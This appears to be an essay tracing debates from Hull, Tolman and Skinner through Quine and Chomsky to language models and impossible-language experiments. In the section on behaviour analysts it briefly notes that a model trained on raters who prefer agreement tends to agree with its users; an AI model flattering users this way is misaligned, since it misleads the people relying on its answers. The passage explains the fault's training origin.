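Hull's variables describe the organism, although *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* stresses that he tied each of them precisely to observable events. He was still a behaviourist, and Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that introductory textbooks leave out behaviourists of his kind. But a psychologist who wants to do without inner variables cannot use his explanation of latent learning.

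Hull's student Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt reported a result in 1940 that resembles the umbrella case. Their rats explored a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other while they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Later, the hungry rats tended to go to the food and the thirsty ones to the water. The rats had the same training, but what they did depended on what they needed. Other experimenters often failed to get this effect with rats that had been thirsty during training, so a rat's needs also seem to affect what it learns.

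### Maps and routes

These results show that the rats had learned something, but not what it was. Rats can learn more than a chain of movements. *The Analysis of Maze Learning* (Maier, 1935) describes experimenters who concluded that a rat first learns a maze by touch and later relies on the sensations of its own movements. On that view, the feeling of one turn could set off the next. But in 1930 D. A. Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze, then put in a floor, and they ran through it correctly, even though running takes different movements.

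Tolman and his colleagues tested this further in a cross-shaped maze, where rats started from either of two opposite arms. Some always found food in the same place, so they had to turn left from one start and right from the other. Others always found it by turning the same way. The rats that had to go to the same place learned much faster. A stimulus-response psychologist could answer that they were approaching something they could see beyond the maze. Later work supported this up to a point, finding that rats learn a place more easily than a turn when there are plenty of landmarks, and the reverse when there are few.

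In Tolman's best-known experiment, rats learned a winding route to food. The experimenters then blocked that route and opened many straight paths radiating outward. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had only learned which response to make should choose path 9 or 10, which most resembled the old one, while rats with something like a map should choose path 6, which pointed towards the food. More rats took path 6 than any other.

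But a lamp shone near the food throughout training and testing. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, points out that the rats could have headed for the light without any stored map, and that accounts of the experiment usually omit this. The objection seems decisive against using this experiment as evidence for maps.

The detour experiments have no such simple flaw. Tolman and Honzik gave rats three routes to food. The two shorter routes shared a final stretch, and when the rats met a barrier there, they usually backed out and took the longest route without first trying the middle-length one. Hull proposed that the two shorter routes both evoke small anticipatory eating movements, and that frustration at the barrier weakens whatever is connected with those movements. This is ingenious, but nobody had observed the movements, and they play much the same role in his explanation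 as a map would.

Tolman did not necessarily think that rats had maps in their heads. Delmore argues that he used the idea of a map as a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, and quotes him describing such notions in 1959 as "merely an aid to thinking". In 1954, Meehl and MacCorquodale, who later defended Skinner against Chomsky, complained that the maps were metaphors covering serious gaps in the theory. Another behaviourist, Edwin Guthrie, joked that Tolman left his rat buried in thought. A map alone does not make an animal move, so Tolman still needed to explain how it led the rat to turn.

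### Serial order

The idea that one movement sets off the next also faced an objection from outside maze research. In *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951), the psychologist Karl Lashley noted that a pianist's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second in a changing order. That leaves too little time for the sensation of one stroke to reach the brain and trigger the next.

Lashley's examples from speech do not depend on speed. The sounds of "right" occur in roughly the reverse order in "tire", so no sound can have a fixed successor. Someone who means to say "our dear old queen" may say "our queer old dean". The sound from "queen" comes out two words early, so it must already have been active in some form before the speaker got to that word. Lashley concluded that something other than the chain of movements sets their order in advance.

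A behaviourist can answer that the speaker has learned whole phrases as units and that several responses may compete at once. Both claims are true, but the competing responses have not yet occurred. A behaviourist who calls them responses is positing inner states that prepare speech and sometimes get mixed up.

### Cells that fire in places

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found better evidence for maps in 1971. They recorded from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and discovered cells, now called place cells, that fired when a rat was in a particular part of its surroundings. In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group reported grid cells in a neighbouring region. Each grid cell fires at many points, which form a triangular lattice across the floor.

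A correlation between cells and places does not show that the cells guide the animal. Mark Packard and James McGaugh went further in 1996 by interfering with the brain. They trained rats to run from one arm of a cross-shaped maze to food, and occasionally started them from the opposite arm. After a week, most went to the place where the food had been. After two weeks, most made their usual turn and ended up in the wrong arm. But when the experimenters numbed the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits, the rats with two weeks' training went to the right place again. They had kept what they learned about the place, though their normal behaviour no longer showed it.

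In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate a few place cells in mice running along a virtual track. Activating cells that normally fired at the reward location made the mice more likely to lick, as if they had arrived there. The experimenters had directly adjusted an inner cause, which Skinner had thought they could not do.

Recent theory also answers Guthrie by explaining how an animal could get from a map to a choice. In *The Hippocampus as a Predictive Map* (2017), Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that place cells encode which places the animal is likely to visit next. For places s and s′, let M(s, s′) be the number of visits to s′ that the animal can expect after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. If R(s′) is the reward at s′, the value of being at s is

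V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where the sum runs over all the places s′. A rat can learn M by wandering about without food. While R is zero everywhere, every place has the same value and the rat has no reason to hurry. When it finds food in one place, the values at all the junctions change at once, because places from which it tends to reach the food soon become more valuable. This is what latent learning looks like.

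The same theory does not easily explain detours. A barrier changes which places lead to which, but M still reflects the old routes until the rat has explored again. A rat that takes the right detour before exploring again needs something more like a record of how places connect. So "the rat has a map" could mean several different proposals, and we need further evidence to choose among them.

### What a longer history can absorb

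A behaviourist can describe each of these results in terms of history. The rat turns left on day 12 because it wandered through the maze for ten days and ate at the end of it on day 11. The confused phrase about the dean has a history of earlier phrases. As with thirst, there is probably some relation between the animal's past and its behaviour.

A simpler case shows what an explanation loses when it leaves out the internal states between input and behaviour. A drinks machine accepts 10p and 20p coins and releases a can when it has received 30p. We could predict what it will do from a list of every coin anyone has ever put in, but we only need to know whether it currently holds nothing, 10p or 20p. Each of these conditions can result from endlessly many histories, which have nothing in common except their effect on the machine. Similarly, swimming through a maze and running through it are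 different histories, and their common effect on the rat explains why either can lead to the same later behaviour.

A behaviourist might accept "states" of this kind as shorthand for groups of histories. That would be reasonable if the animal's past were the only way to affect the states. But Packard and McGaugh's rats had the same training and faced the same maze, and an injection into the brain made them behave differently. The behaviourist can add the injection to the history, but predicting its effect requires knowing what the caudate nucleus was contributing, which is a fact about the inside of the rat.

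An explanation of latent learning has to distinguish what an animal has learned from what it is inclined to do, although Hull's habits and incentives would provide that distinction. An explanation of slips of the tongue has to include states that prepare for later words before the speaker reaches them. The brain experiments are the strongest evidence for inner states, because they change behaviour by changing such a state directly. Skinner was therefore wrong to think that psychologists could always leave inner states out.

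A further question is whether the states are about anything. The formula for V(s) doesn't require s to be a place. Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues reported in 2017 that when rats used a joystick to adjust the pitch of a tone, some hippocampal cells fired at particular pitches, and that some of these cells were place cells when the rats ran around. One could say that such a cell represents a place in one task and a pitch in the other. One could also, as Chomsky would, describe only what makes the cell fire and what its firing leads to, and still predict the same turns in the maze.

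## Whether evidence can single out one set of inner rules

Evidence that a speaker has inner states does not establish which rules, if any, those states carry out. Linguists can often write different sets of rules that produce the same sentences. From 1968, Quine and Chomsky argued about whether anything could make one of those sets the one the speaker actually uses.

### Dispositions and probabilities

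Quine and Chomsky first debated whether dispositions could replace inner rules altogether. Quine had described a language as a complex of dispositions to verbal behaviour. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions* (1968), Chomsky took this to mean a set of probabilities for utterances in definable circumstances. He objected, as he later would to Place, that almost every sentence has a probability near zero. He wrote that, judged by the evidence, he was no more likely to produce a given English sentence than a given Japanese one.

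Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, replied that Chomsky had mentioned circumstances and then ignored them. Solubility would be just as useless a notion if we ignored whether the substance was in water. For Quine, the relevant circumstance was a questionnaire, in which someone offers the speaker a sentence and the speaker assents, dissents, hesitates or finds it bizarre. An English speaker standing in the rain will almost certainly say "yes" to "Is it raining?" and look blank when asked the same question in Japanese.

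Chomsky repeated his point in 1975, in a passage quoted in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (Childers, Hvorecký and Majer, 2021). He imagined a table giving the probability of each response in each situation, and said that almost every entry would be zero. Quine's reply still works, because if the situation is a yes-or-no question, a few responses have nearly all the probability. But the reply changes what the dispositions are supposed to explain, from what people say unprompted to how they judge sentences that someone else has chosen.

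Childers and colleagues object that learning such conditional probabilities by counting would take immense amounts of data. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks children learn by keeping a tally, but Quine did not think that. He accepted that speakers must have "some recursive habit of mind" for building sentences, one that can apply again to its own results. Chomsky pointed out in a note to his 1968 paper that a set of dispositions is as much a theorist's construction as a grammar is. He thought constructing one was pointless because it would have no interesting properties. By this stage Quine and Chomsky agreed that something in the speaker generates sentences, but disagreed about how much a linguist can find out about it.

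### Fitting and guiding

Quine imagined two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and the other a streamlined system by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that the two are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they yield exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike.

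Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who studied it, because a grammar guides speech only if it helps cause it, which fitting does not require. Quine held that a rule guides only people who can state it, so neither grammar guides people who grew up speaking English, though both fit their speech.

Chomsky needed a rule that guides speakers who cannot state it. Quine didn't reject this idea outright. He said that if one system guides a speaker and an equivalent one does not, the difference must show up in what the speaker is disposed to do. Since the two systems agree about which sentences the speaker accepts, he suggested that the difference might show up in which transformations of a sentence the speaker will make, or which inferences the speaker will draw from it.

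That is a reasonable demand, but Quine's definition of guiding is too narrow. Suppose the boys grow up and forget their textbooks, but still build their sentences in the different ways they learned at school. They can no longer state the rules they learned, but those rules are still part of what causes them to speak as they do. If guiding is causal, as Quine said, a speaker's ability to state a rule is only one sign that the rule guides him.

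### Two trees for one string

A very small language shows what is at stake. Its sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on, and each of these two grammars generates all of them and nothing else:

- S → aS | a
- S → Sa | a

The arrow means "can consist of" and the vertical bar means "or". In the first grammar, a sentence is either an "a" followed by a shorter sentence or a single "a". In the second, the shorter sentence comes before the "a".

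The grammars give "aaa" different structures. In the first grammar's tree, the top S branches into an "a" on the left and an S on the right. The lower S branches into the second "a" and an S containing the third, so the second and third letters form a unit without the first. The second grammar's tree is the mirror image, so the first and second letters form a unit without the third. Quine's own example was a sentence "ABC" that one grammar divides into "AB" and "C" and another into "A" and "BC". He asked how anyone could find out which division is right.

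Quine thought that asking speakers which rules they follow would be circular, because we don't understand the question ourselves. Even if they all gave the same answer, we might not know what their agreement meant. He drew a comparison with experiments by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, in which people judged whether one sound was twice as loud as another. Their answers were strikingly uniform, but Quine could not tell whether they heard the sounds in the same way or misjudged the physical volume in the same way.

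His suggestion about transformations is more promising. Suppose the little language also has a word "p" that can replace any S inside a longer one. The first grammar then allows "aaa" to become "ap" or "aap", while the second allows "pa" or "paa". If a speaker accepts "ap" and rejects "pa", we have a reason to prefer the first grammar. Someone could save the second by letting "p" replace any stretch of letters at the end of a string, much as a linguist can keep a translation of "gavagai" by adjusting how the words for "same" are translated. But the new rule for "p" doesn't use the units in the second grammar's trees, and if every further rule ignores them too, there is little reason to believe in them.

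English has expressions that work somewhat like "p". Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, gives two grammars for a fragment of English. In "Smith likes every dog", one grammar groups "likes every dog" together and the other groups "Smith likes". If we add "and Jones does too", "does" stands in for "likes every dog", which favours the first grouping. But we can also say "Smith likes, and Jones fears, every dog", where "Smith likes" seems to be a unit. Some linguists therefore allow both groupings, while others keep the first and explain the second sentence in another way. The evidence is relevant to the choice, but linguists have to interpret it to decide which grammar it supports.

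Ludlow also objects that grammars were always meant to do more than match the sentences of a language. "Flying planes can be dangerous" can mean that it is dangerous to fly planes or that planes in flight are dangerous, and linguists explain the two meanings by two structures. The same structures help explain why "often" can go before or after "flying planes" but not between them. Quine could accept all of this, since people who understand the sentence differently will draw different inferences from it. He also agreed that trees are useful, because grammarians can state the rules for new sentences more simply if they refer to the structure of old ones. "The philosopher whose most eminent pupil was Plato was bald", an example from Geach, contains the words "Plato was bald" but does not mean that Plato was bald. Quine only doubted that a tree's usefulness to grammarians showed that it was in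 the speaker.

Measuring mental effort would not settle that by itself, because the results also depend on how people use their grammar. If listeners found a long string of "a"s no harder to follow than a short one, the finding could support either grammar, depending on what we assume about listening. If they combine letters into units as soon as they can, the second grammar explains the finding, because each new "a" joins everything before it. Under the first grammar, they could combine nothing until the string ended, so they would have to hold more and more unattached letters in memory. If they instead start from the top of the tree and predict what comes next, the first grammar explains the finding, because they need to keep only one prediction in mind. The second grammar would require them to predict the whole tree before placing the first letter.

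### Underdetermination or indeterminacy

Chomsky thought this was the normal condition of science. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) and *Rules and Representations* (1980), he argued that Quine had only rediscovered underdetermination, in the case of grammars as in that of translation. As Ludlow summarises the answers, a grammar has to fit not only judgements about sentences but also what we know about how children acquire language, how adults process it and how brain damage impairs it. Linguists can then choose a grammar by ordinary inference to the best theory, and if two grammars still do equally well, they can choose the simpler one, as other scientists would.

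Quine wanted more caution about evidence of this kind, especially about features that all languages are supposed to share. If every known language grouped words in the same way, that would suggest that children come prepared for it. But someone might claim that every language has subjects and predicates because each has expressions that translate ours. Quine asked how we would know that the translation had not imposed them. His warning about this method is fair, but it does not apply when linguists identify a unit by what speakers can move or replace within their own language.

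Quine denied that indeterminacy is just underdetermination because he thought that settling physics would still leave translation open. A. W. Moore states this reason more precisely in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with all the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with all the same arrangements of the basic states that physics describes. Two theories of the universe might be empirically equivalent but differ about those states. Only one of them is then true, and the choice between them is merely underdetermined. Quine held that two translation manuals could be physically equivalent and still differ. Nothing would then make either one the right one, so the choice between them is indeterminate.

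Suppose Quine was right about translation. It still would not follow that the choice between grammars is indeterminate. Two computers could each print every string of "a"s, one by the first grammar and the other by the second, and an engineer could find the difference in what their circuits do. The same is presumably true of the Danish schoolboys' brains. Chomsky's claims about I-language are claims about the state of a speaker's brain, so by Quine's own test there is a fact about whether they are true, provided that the rival grammars correspond to physically different states. If they don't, then the linguist has described a single state in two notations. This gives Quine's doubt a more exact form: we need to know which physical differences would count as a difference in grammar. (The question returns when two descriptions of a neural network's circuits both fit its behaviour.)

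Moore also asks how Quine can know that the choice between two biological theories is merely underdetermined while the choice between two translation manuals is indeterminate, if we cannot already tell from physics which choices are indeterminate. Quine might answer that speech dispositions are the only physical facts relevant to translation. But someone could propose facts about the nervous system, or about the causal relations between words and things, and Quine would need a better reason to exclude them than that people learn language from public cues.

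Neither Quine nor Chomsky proved his case. Quine wanted linguists to say in advance what would make one set of unstated rules the right one. Chomsky thought that no science meets this demand, and that the criteria become clearer as the theories improve. In 1970 Quine allowed that if linguists clarified their criteria, further inquiry might convince him that speakers have one particular system of rules and not an equivalent one. According to Ludlow, Quine eventually saw that one could accept his argument about meanings without accepting his argument about grammars. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, describes a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine. King argues that Chomsky did not, and recommends Devitt's view that grammars describe sentences and not minds.

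Chomsky seems to have the stronger case that there can be a fact about which inner rules speakers follow. But Quine was right that agreement about which sentences are grammatical is far from enough to identify those rules. Identifying them requires evidence that depends on how speakers group words but does not require them to answer questions about grammar.

### Where people hear a click

Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever published a well-known attempt to get such evidence in 1965. Listeners heard a sentence in one ear and a brief click in the other, then wrote down the sentence and marked where the click had been. In "That he was happy was evident from the way he smiled", the main break comes between "happy" and the second "was". Fodor and Bever made nine copies of each sentence. One copy had the click in the break, and the others had it at various distances before or after the break.

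Listeners often misplaced the click, and their mistakes tended to move it towards the break. They were more accurate when the click was in the break. Fodor and Bever concluded that listeners perceive a clause as a unit that resists interruption. The experiment avoids Quine's circle because nobody asked the listeners what the units were.

In 1966 Merrill Garrett, Bever and Fodor tested whether the listeners were only responding to pauses or changes of pitch. They spliced the same recording of "hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical" after "In her" and after "Your". The break comes before "Anna" with the first beginning and after "Anna" with the second. The reported positions of the clicks shifted accordingly, although the sound around the break was identical.

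The splicing did not rule out guesswork. Listeners who have lost track of the click may put it wherever the sentence seems to divide. Arthur Reber and John Anderson reported in 1970 that people led to expect very faint clicks tended to place them at breaks even when the recording contained no clicks. If so, the breaks influence how people remember or guess, and may not affect what they hear. The same year, Virginia Holmes and Kenneth Forster asked listeners to press a button as soon as they heard a click. Listeners responded faster when the click came at a major break, which guessing about its position does not explain. Both results still support the idea that listeners divide sentences at these points.

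The experiments are less useful for choosing between detailed trees. Bever, James Lackner and Robert Kirk found in 1969 that clicks moved to the boundaries of clauses but not noticeably to those of smaller phrases. Paul Chapin and colleagues reported in 1972 that clicks did move to the boundaries of smaller phrases. If clicks move only to clause boundaries, we cannot use them to determine whether "Smith likes every dog" divides after "Smith" or after "likes".

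### Rhythms in the brain

In 2016 Nai Ding and colleagues looked for phrases directly in brain activity. They synthesised Chinese syllables one at a time, each lasting a quarter of a second, and joined them without pauses. Each sentence had four syllables, two for the noun phrase and two for the verb phrase. Syllables therefore arrived four times a second, phrases twice and sentences once, but only the syllable rhythm was present in the sound. While people listened, the experimenters recorded their brains' magnetic fields.

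Chinese speakers' brain activity showed peaks at 4, 2 and 1 cycles per second, while that of English speakers who knew no Chinese showed only the peak at 4. To test whether the peak at 2 came from phrases, the experimenters also used sentences with a one-syllable verb followed by a three-syllable noun phrase. These sentences had no phrase boundary halfway through, and the peak at 2 disappeared. English speakers showed similar rhythms for English sentences such as "new plans gave hope". The rhythms remained in a further experiment that kept each word equally predictable from the one before, so listeners were not just reacting to surprising words.

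These rhythms could arise without a grammar. Every sentence of the form "new plans gave hope" has an adjective first and a verb third, so the kinds of word also repeat at regular intervals. Stefan Frank and Jinbiao Yang showed in 2018 that a model with no grammar could produce similar peaks. It represented each word by a list of numbers derived from the words that appear near it in ordinary text. Words of the same kind have similar lists, so the numbers rise and fall in time with the phrases.

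Peiqing Jin, Yuhan Lu and Ding responded in 2020 with an experiment using sequences of words for living and non-living things. Listeners grouped the words into chunks by rules they had just learned, and their slow brain rhythms followed the chunks better than the properties of the individual words. This is good evidence against the simplest version of Frank and Yang's explanation, although a rule learned for an experiment may work differently from a rule of grammar. Intonation is another possible cause. Anastasia Glushko, David Poeppel and Karsten Steinhauer reported in 2022 that the rhythms also depend on a sentence's intonation, including the intonation that listeners silently supply when the recording has none.

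In 1992, Chomsky doubted that results of this kind could do much to support a linguistic theory. In the passage that *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)* discusses, he argues that theories of language are better established than theories of the recorded brain activity. A match between a brain response and a linguistic distinction is therefore better evidence that the response means something than that the distinction is real. This is partly true of Ding's experiment, because the experimenters relied on a grammar to locate the phrases. But the peak at 2 Hz could have remained when they moved the phrase boundary, which would have counted against their explanation.

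Even so, the experiment doesn't exclude Ludlow's second grammar, which would group "new plans gave" and leave "hope" outside. That grammar also treats "new plans" as a unit, so it too puts a boundary halfway through the sentence. Working out whether it predicts a weaker peak at 2 cycles per second, or none, would require knowing what the brain does when a phrase ends.

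## Whether language models vindicate behaviourism

Frank and Yang's model reproduced the brain rhythms using only information about which words occur near each other. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn from text without a built-in grammar, and they write fluent English. Some people have concluded that Skinner was right, and others that Chomsky was wrong. These are different conclusions, with different evidence for each.

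### Prediction and reward

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that set the strengths of its connections, start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The network takes in the start of a passage, such as "She opened her", and assigns a probability to each possible next token.
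2. The training program looks up the token that actually follows, say "umbrella", and calculates the error as −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token.
3. The program works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, and shifts them all a little in the direction that reduces it.

In effect, step 3 raises the network's score for "umbrella" in proportion to 1 − p, so the score changes very little if the network already gave that token a high probability. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner similarly proposed that an animal in Pavlov's procedure learns from food only to the extent that it did not expect the food.

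In operant conditioning, which Skinner thought far more important, a rat has to press the bar before anything can reinforce the pressing. But during this stage of training the network does nothing that could earn a reward, because the program supplies the right answer every time.

Developers usually add a second stage that is much closer to Skinner. The network writes a whole answer to a prompt, and the answer receives a score r from a person, from a program that imitates people's preferences, or from an automatic check of a calculation. In the simplest method, the program changes the parameters in proportion to

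(r − b) × ∇ log P(answer | prompt),

where b is the average score and ∇ log P is the direction of change that would make the answer more probable. Answers that score above average become more probable, and answers that score below average become less so. The prompt has the role of a discriminative stimulus. The method also escapes Chomsky's complaint that Skinner identified reinforcers only after the fact, since the developers decide what earns a high score before the network answers.

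A language model learns most of its grammar before it receives any reward. It resembles Tolman's rats in this, which learned the maze first and used what they had learned once they found food. The comparison is imperfect, because long training with rewards on problems with checkable answers can also teach a model new skills.

### The probability of a new sentence

Chomsky had objected to Quine that nearly every sentence has a probability near zero. The probabilities that language models give to sentences are also tiny, but one can calculate and compare them. By the chain rule of probability,

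P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

Suppose a model gives the successive words of "The woman took her umbrella" probabilities of 0.05, 0.002, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.004. The probability of the whole sentence is their product, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the model gives "furiously" a probability of 10⁻⁷ after the same first four words, then "The woman took her furiously" is 40,000 times less probable. The model can make this comparison even if neither sentence occurs in its training text.

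Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics could not distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. He contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but he thought it fair to assume that no part of either had ever occurred in English. Any statistical model would therefore treat them as equally remote from English. That is true of a model that only counts pairs of words, because it multiplies the probabilities of the pairs, and one pair with a count of zero makes the whole product zero.

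In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tested Chomsky's two sentences on a model that reaches each word from the previous one through one of 16 hidden classes:

P(w′ | w) = Σ P(w′ | c) P(c | w),

where the sum runs over the classes c. He fitted the model to newspaper text without telling it what the classes were. If "green" tends to lead to a class that produces plural nouns, the model can give "green ideas" a reasonable probability without having met the phrase. The grammatical sentence came out about 200,000 times more probable than its reverse.

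This refutes Chomsky's claim about statistical models, but he was still right that being grammatical is different from being probable. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give an example from GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Experimenters therefore test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to strings that differ in only one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is".

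Pereira's result is also awkward for a behaviourist, because his model succeeds by using hidden classes between one word and the next. Later models depend even more on what lies between input and output. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a table showing how strongly each token leads to every other would have about 2.5 billion entries. The smallest version of GPT-2 has only about 120 million parameters, so it cannot store a separate entry for every pair of tokens, let alone for every longer context.

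### The case for Skinner and Quine

Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that language models have learned grammar without the methods that some linguists considered essential. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT to explain how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. It wrote a coherent story about ants that build a warship armed with miniature torpedoes, and he found no match online for the story's opening.

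He also argues that a trained model is a theory of language. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square, and writes

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r².

If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, the physicist has found evidence for the inverse-square law by fitting a parameter. Training a language model similarly searches a huge space of possible theories, but it is not obvious from the parameters which theory the search has found.

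In the abstract of an earlier version, Piantadosi claimed that language models undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" made by generative linguists. He dropped "virtually every" from the published abstract. The more cautious wording is better, because children become fluent after hearing far less language than the models are trained on. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) put the difference at several orders of magnitude in their reply, *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*. The models can show that grammar is learnable from text, but they do not explain how a child learns it from so little.

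Piantadosi's argument is about innateness and gives Skinner little support. He mentions training on human feedback only in a footnote. He also thinks that models infer the hidden structure of sentences because it helps them predict the next word, and that their inner states come to resemble the syntax trees that linguists draw. Skinner's defenders had said that psychologists did not need to posit such inner structure.

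Quine's account fares somewhat better, because a model acquires its verbal dispositions from public evidence alone, and the probabilities of its responses depend on the circumstances, as he told Chomsky they should. But in Quine's account, a child learns its first sentences by connecting them with things it can see. A model trained only on text skips that stage, so its success is not evidence for or against the view that a child begins to learn a language through stimulus meaning.

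Behaviour analysts have made a more practical case. A post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International recommends studying AI systems as behaviour analysts study animals, arguing that all interesting behaviour results from a learning history and a current context. It endorses an essay by Mehdi Bugallo, who argues that cognitivism, the leading school in psychology, is wrong and prevents people from understanding AI. The post likens Bugallo's argument to Skinner's complaint that fictional inner causes distract psychologists from solving practical problems.

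This is sensible advice for some purposes. If the people who score a model's answers prefer answers that agree with them, the model will tend to agree with its users, and the training history explains the fault and suggests a remedy. Dennett objected that Skinner's method was useless once the history was lost, but developers can keep the training text and the scores, and train another model with one thing changed. No psychologist has had such a complete record of a person. Still, having this record does not make a network's inner states fictional.

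Childers and colleagues drew the opposite lesson in 2021. They argued that behaviourism, connectionism and deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) had each failed to support empiricism, the view that knowledge and the content of the mind come mainly or entirely from the senses. In their view, Quine's learner needed some prior apparatus besides counting, and the choices engineers make when they set up a network raise the same problem. They concluded that machines would reach the human level only by combining learning with prior structure, along broadly Kantian lines.

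For fluent language, that forecast now looks too pessimistic, since engineers do not build grammars into the leading models. But they do build in other things, such as attention, a mechanism that lets a prediction depend on a much earlier word. Piantadosi thinks attention is probably what most distinguishes the new models from their popular predecessors. So Childers and colleagues are right that the learner contributes something. This is a problem only for an extreme empiricist, and Quine was not one, because he thought children had standards of similarity before they learned any words.

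### Impossible languages

Chomsky thought that children, unlike language models, are prepared specifically for human languages. In a 2023 newspaper article with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, he wrote that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language breaks constraints that all human languages supposedly obey, for example by using a word count to decide where a grammatical marker goes. If a model learns every kind of language equally well, its success with English can't explain why human languages are the way they are.

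Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. They trained five models for each language. Some versions shuffled the tokens of each sentence randomly, in a way fixed by the sentence's length, or within small groups. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third kind, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four tokens or four words after the verb.

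They compared the models by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is P(text)^(−1/n). A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity was highest on random shuffles, second highest on the orders fixed by length, and lowest on ordinary English. On the reversed languages and the ones with counting rules, it was much closer to the level for English.

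By the chain rule, multiplying the conditional probabilities of a sentence's words gives the same result from last to first as from first to last. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on English as on reversed English, or on any other rearrangement that can be undone. Any gap between English and such a language comes from the learner. Random shuffling is different because it adds uncertainty that no learner could remove.

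Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the models failed only on languages that anyone would expect to be hard. Randomly shuffled sentences have no word order to learn. When each sentence length has its own arbitrary order, the model has to learn many arbitrary languages at once. They think a language model's success with any impossible language counts against it as a model of human learners.

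They are right that the shuffles are a poor test of Chomsky's idea. The counting rules are a better test, since "put the marker four words after the verb" is nearly as simple as "put the marker right after the verb". Here too Kallini and colleagues found that the models learned the natural rule best but also learned the unnatural ones.

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the experiment to 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences so that every model learned from the same content. In 11 of the languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its rearranged versions throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not significant. But perplexity did not separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. For instance, real Russian, Turkish and Arabic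 had higher perplexities than English with its tokens rearranged in groups of three.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 did almost no better overall on real languages than on altered ones. They compared each of nine languages with six altered versions, and GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about the number expected by chance (p = 0.892). It did better on the real language in eight of nine cases when they swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when they reversed whole sentences.

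The disagreement may come partly from how the experimenters divided up the text. Kallini and colleagues shuffled tokens that were often fragments of words, so "books", "he" and "lf" from "bookshelf" could end up in different places. Ziv and colleagues divided text at the spaces, which kept words whole. They also used different training settings, and they acknowledge that such choices could have affected the results. One of their changes only swapped the first and third words of each sentence, so a tiny difference there is unsurprising. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large gap, with a final error of 1.81 for reversed sentences and 0.83 for natural ones, but it used only one training run for each language.

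Model size also matters. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with much larger models. The table shows the percentage by which each change to a language raised perplexity above that of the matching unaltered language. B stands for billions of parameters.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
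| Order fixed by length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Reversal after a marker | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

For the largest model, the counting rule made hardly any difference, which is close to what Chomsky predicted. But Jia and colleagues fine-tuned the large models, which had already been trained on vast amounts of ordinary text. A person who speaks English can also learn to read it backwards. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model can adapt its English than of which languages it could learn from scratch.

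Together, the studies refute the claim that models learn all languages equally easily, since nearly all the models had trouble with some rearrangements. The studies also give little reason to think that models share a specifically human resistance to counting rules. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) makes a fair criticism of the whole approach when it calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages arbitrary, because the ranking is not based on which linguistic rules each language breaks.

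A better-supported explanation is that the models favour information locality, which means that words that help predict each other tend to occur close together. According to *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026), the hardest languages in these studies are mostly those that disrupt such local patterns. Human languages also show this tendency, perhaps because people too process speech one word at a time.

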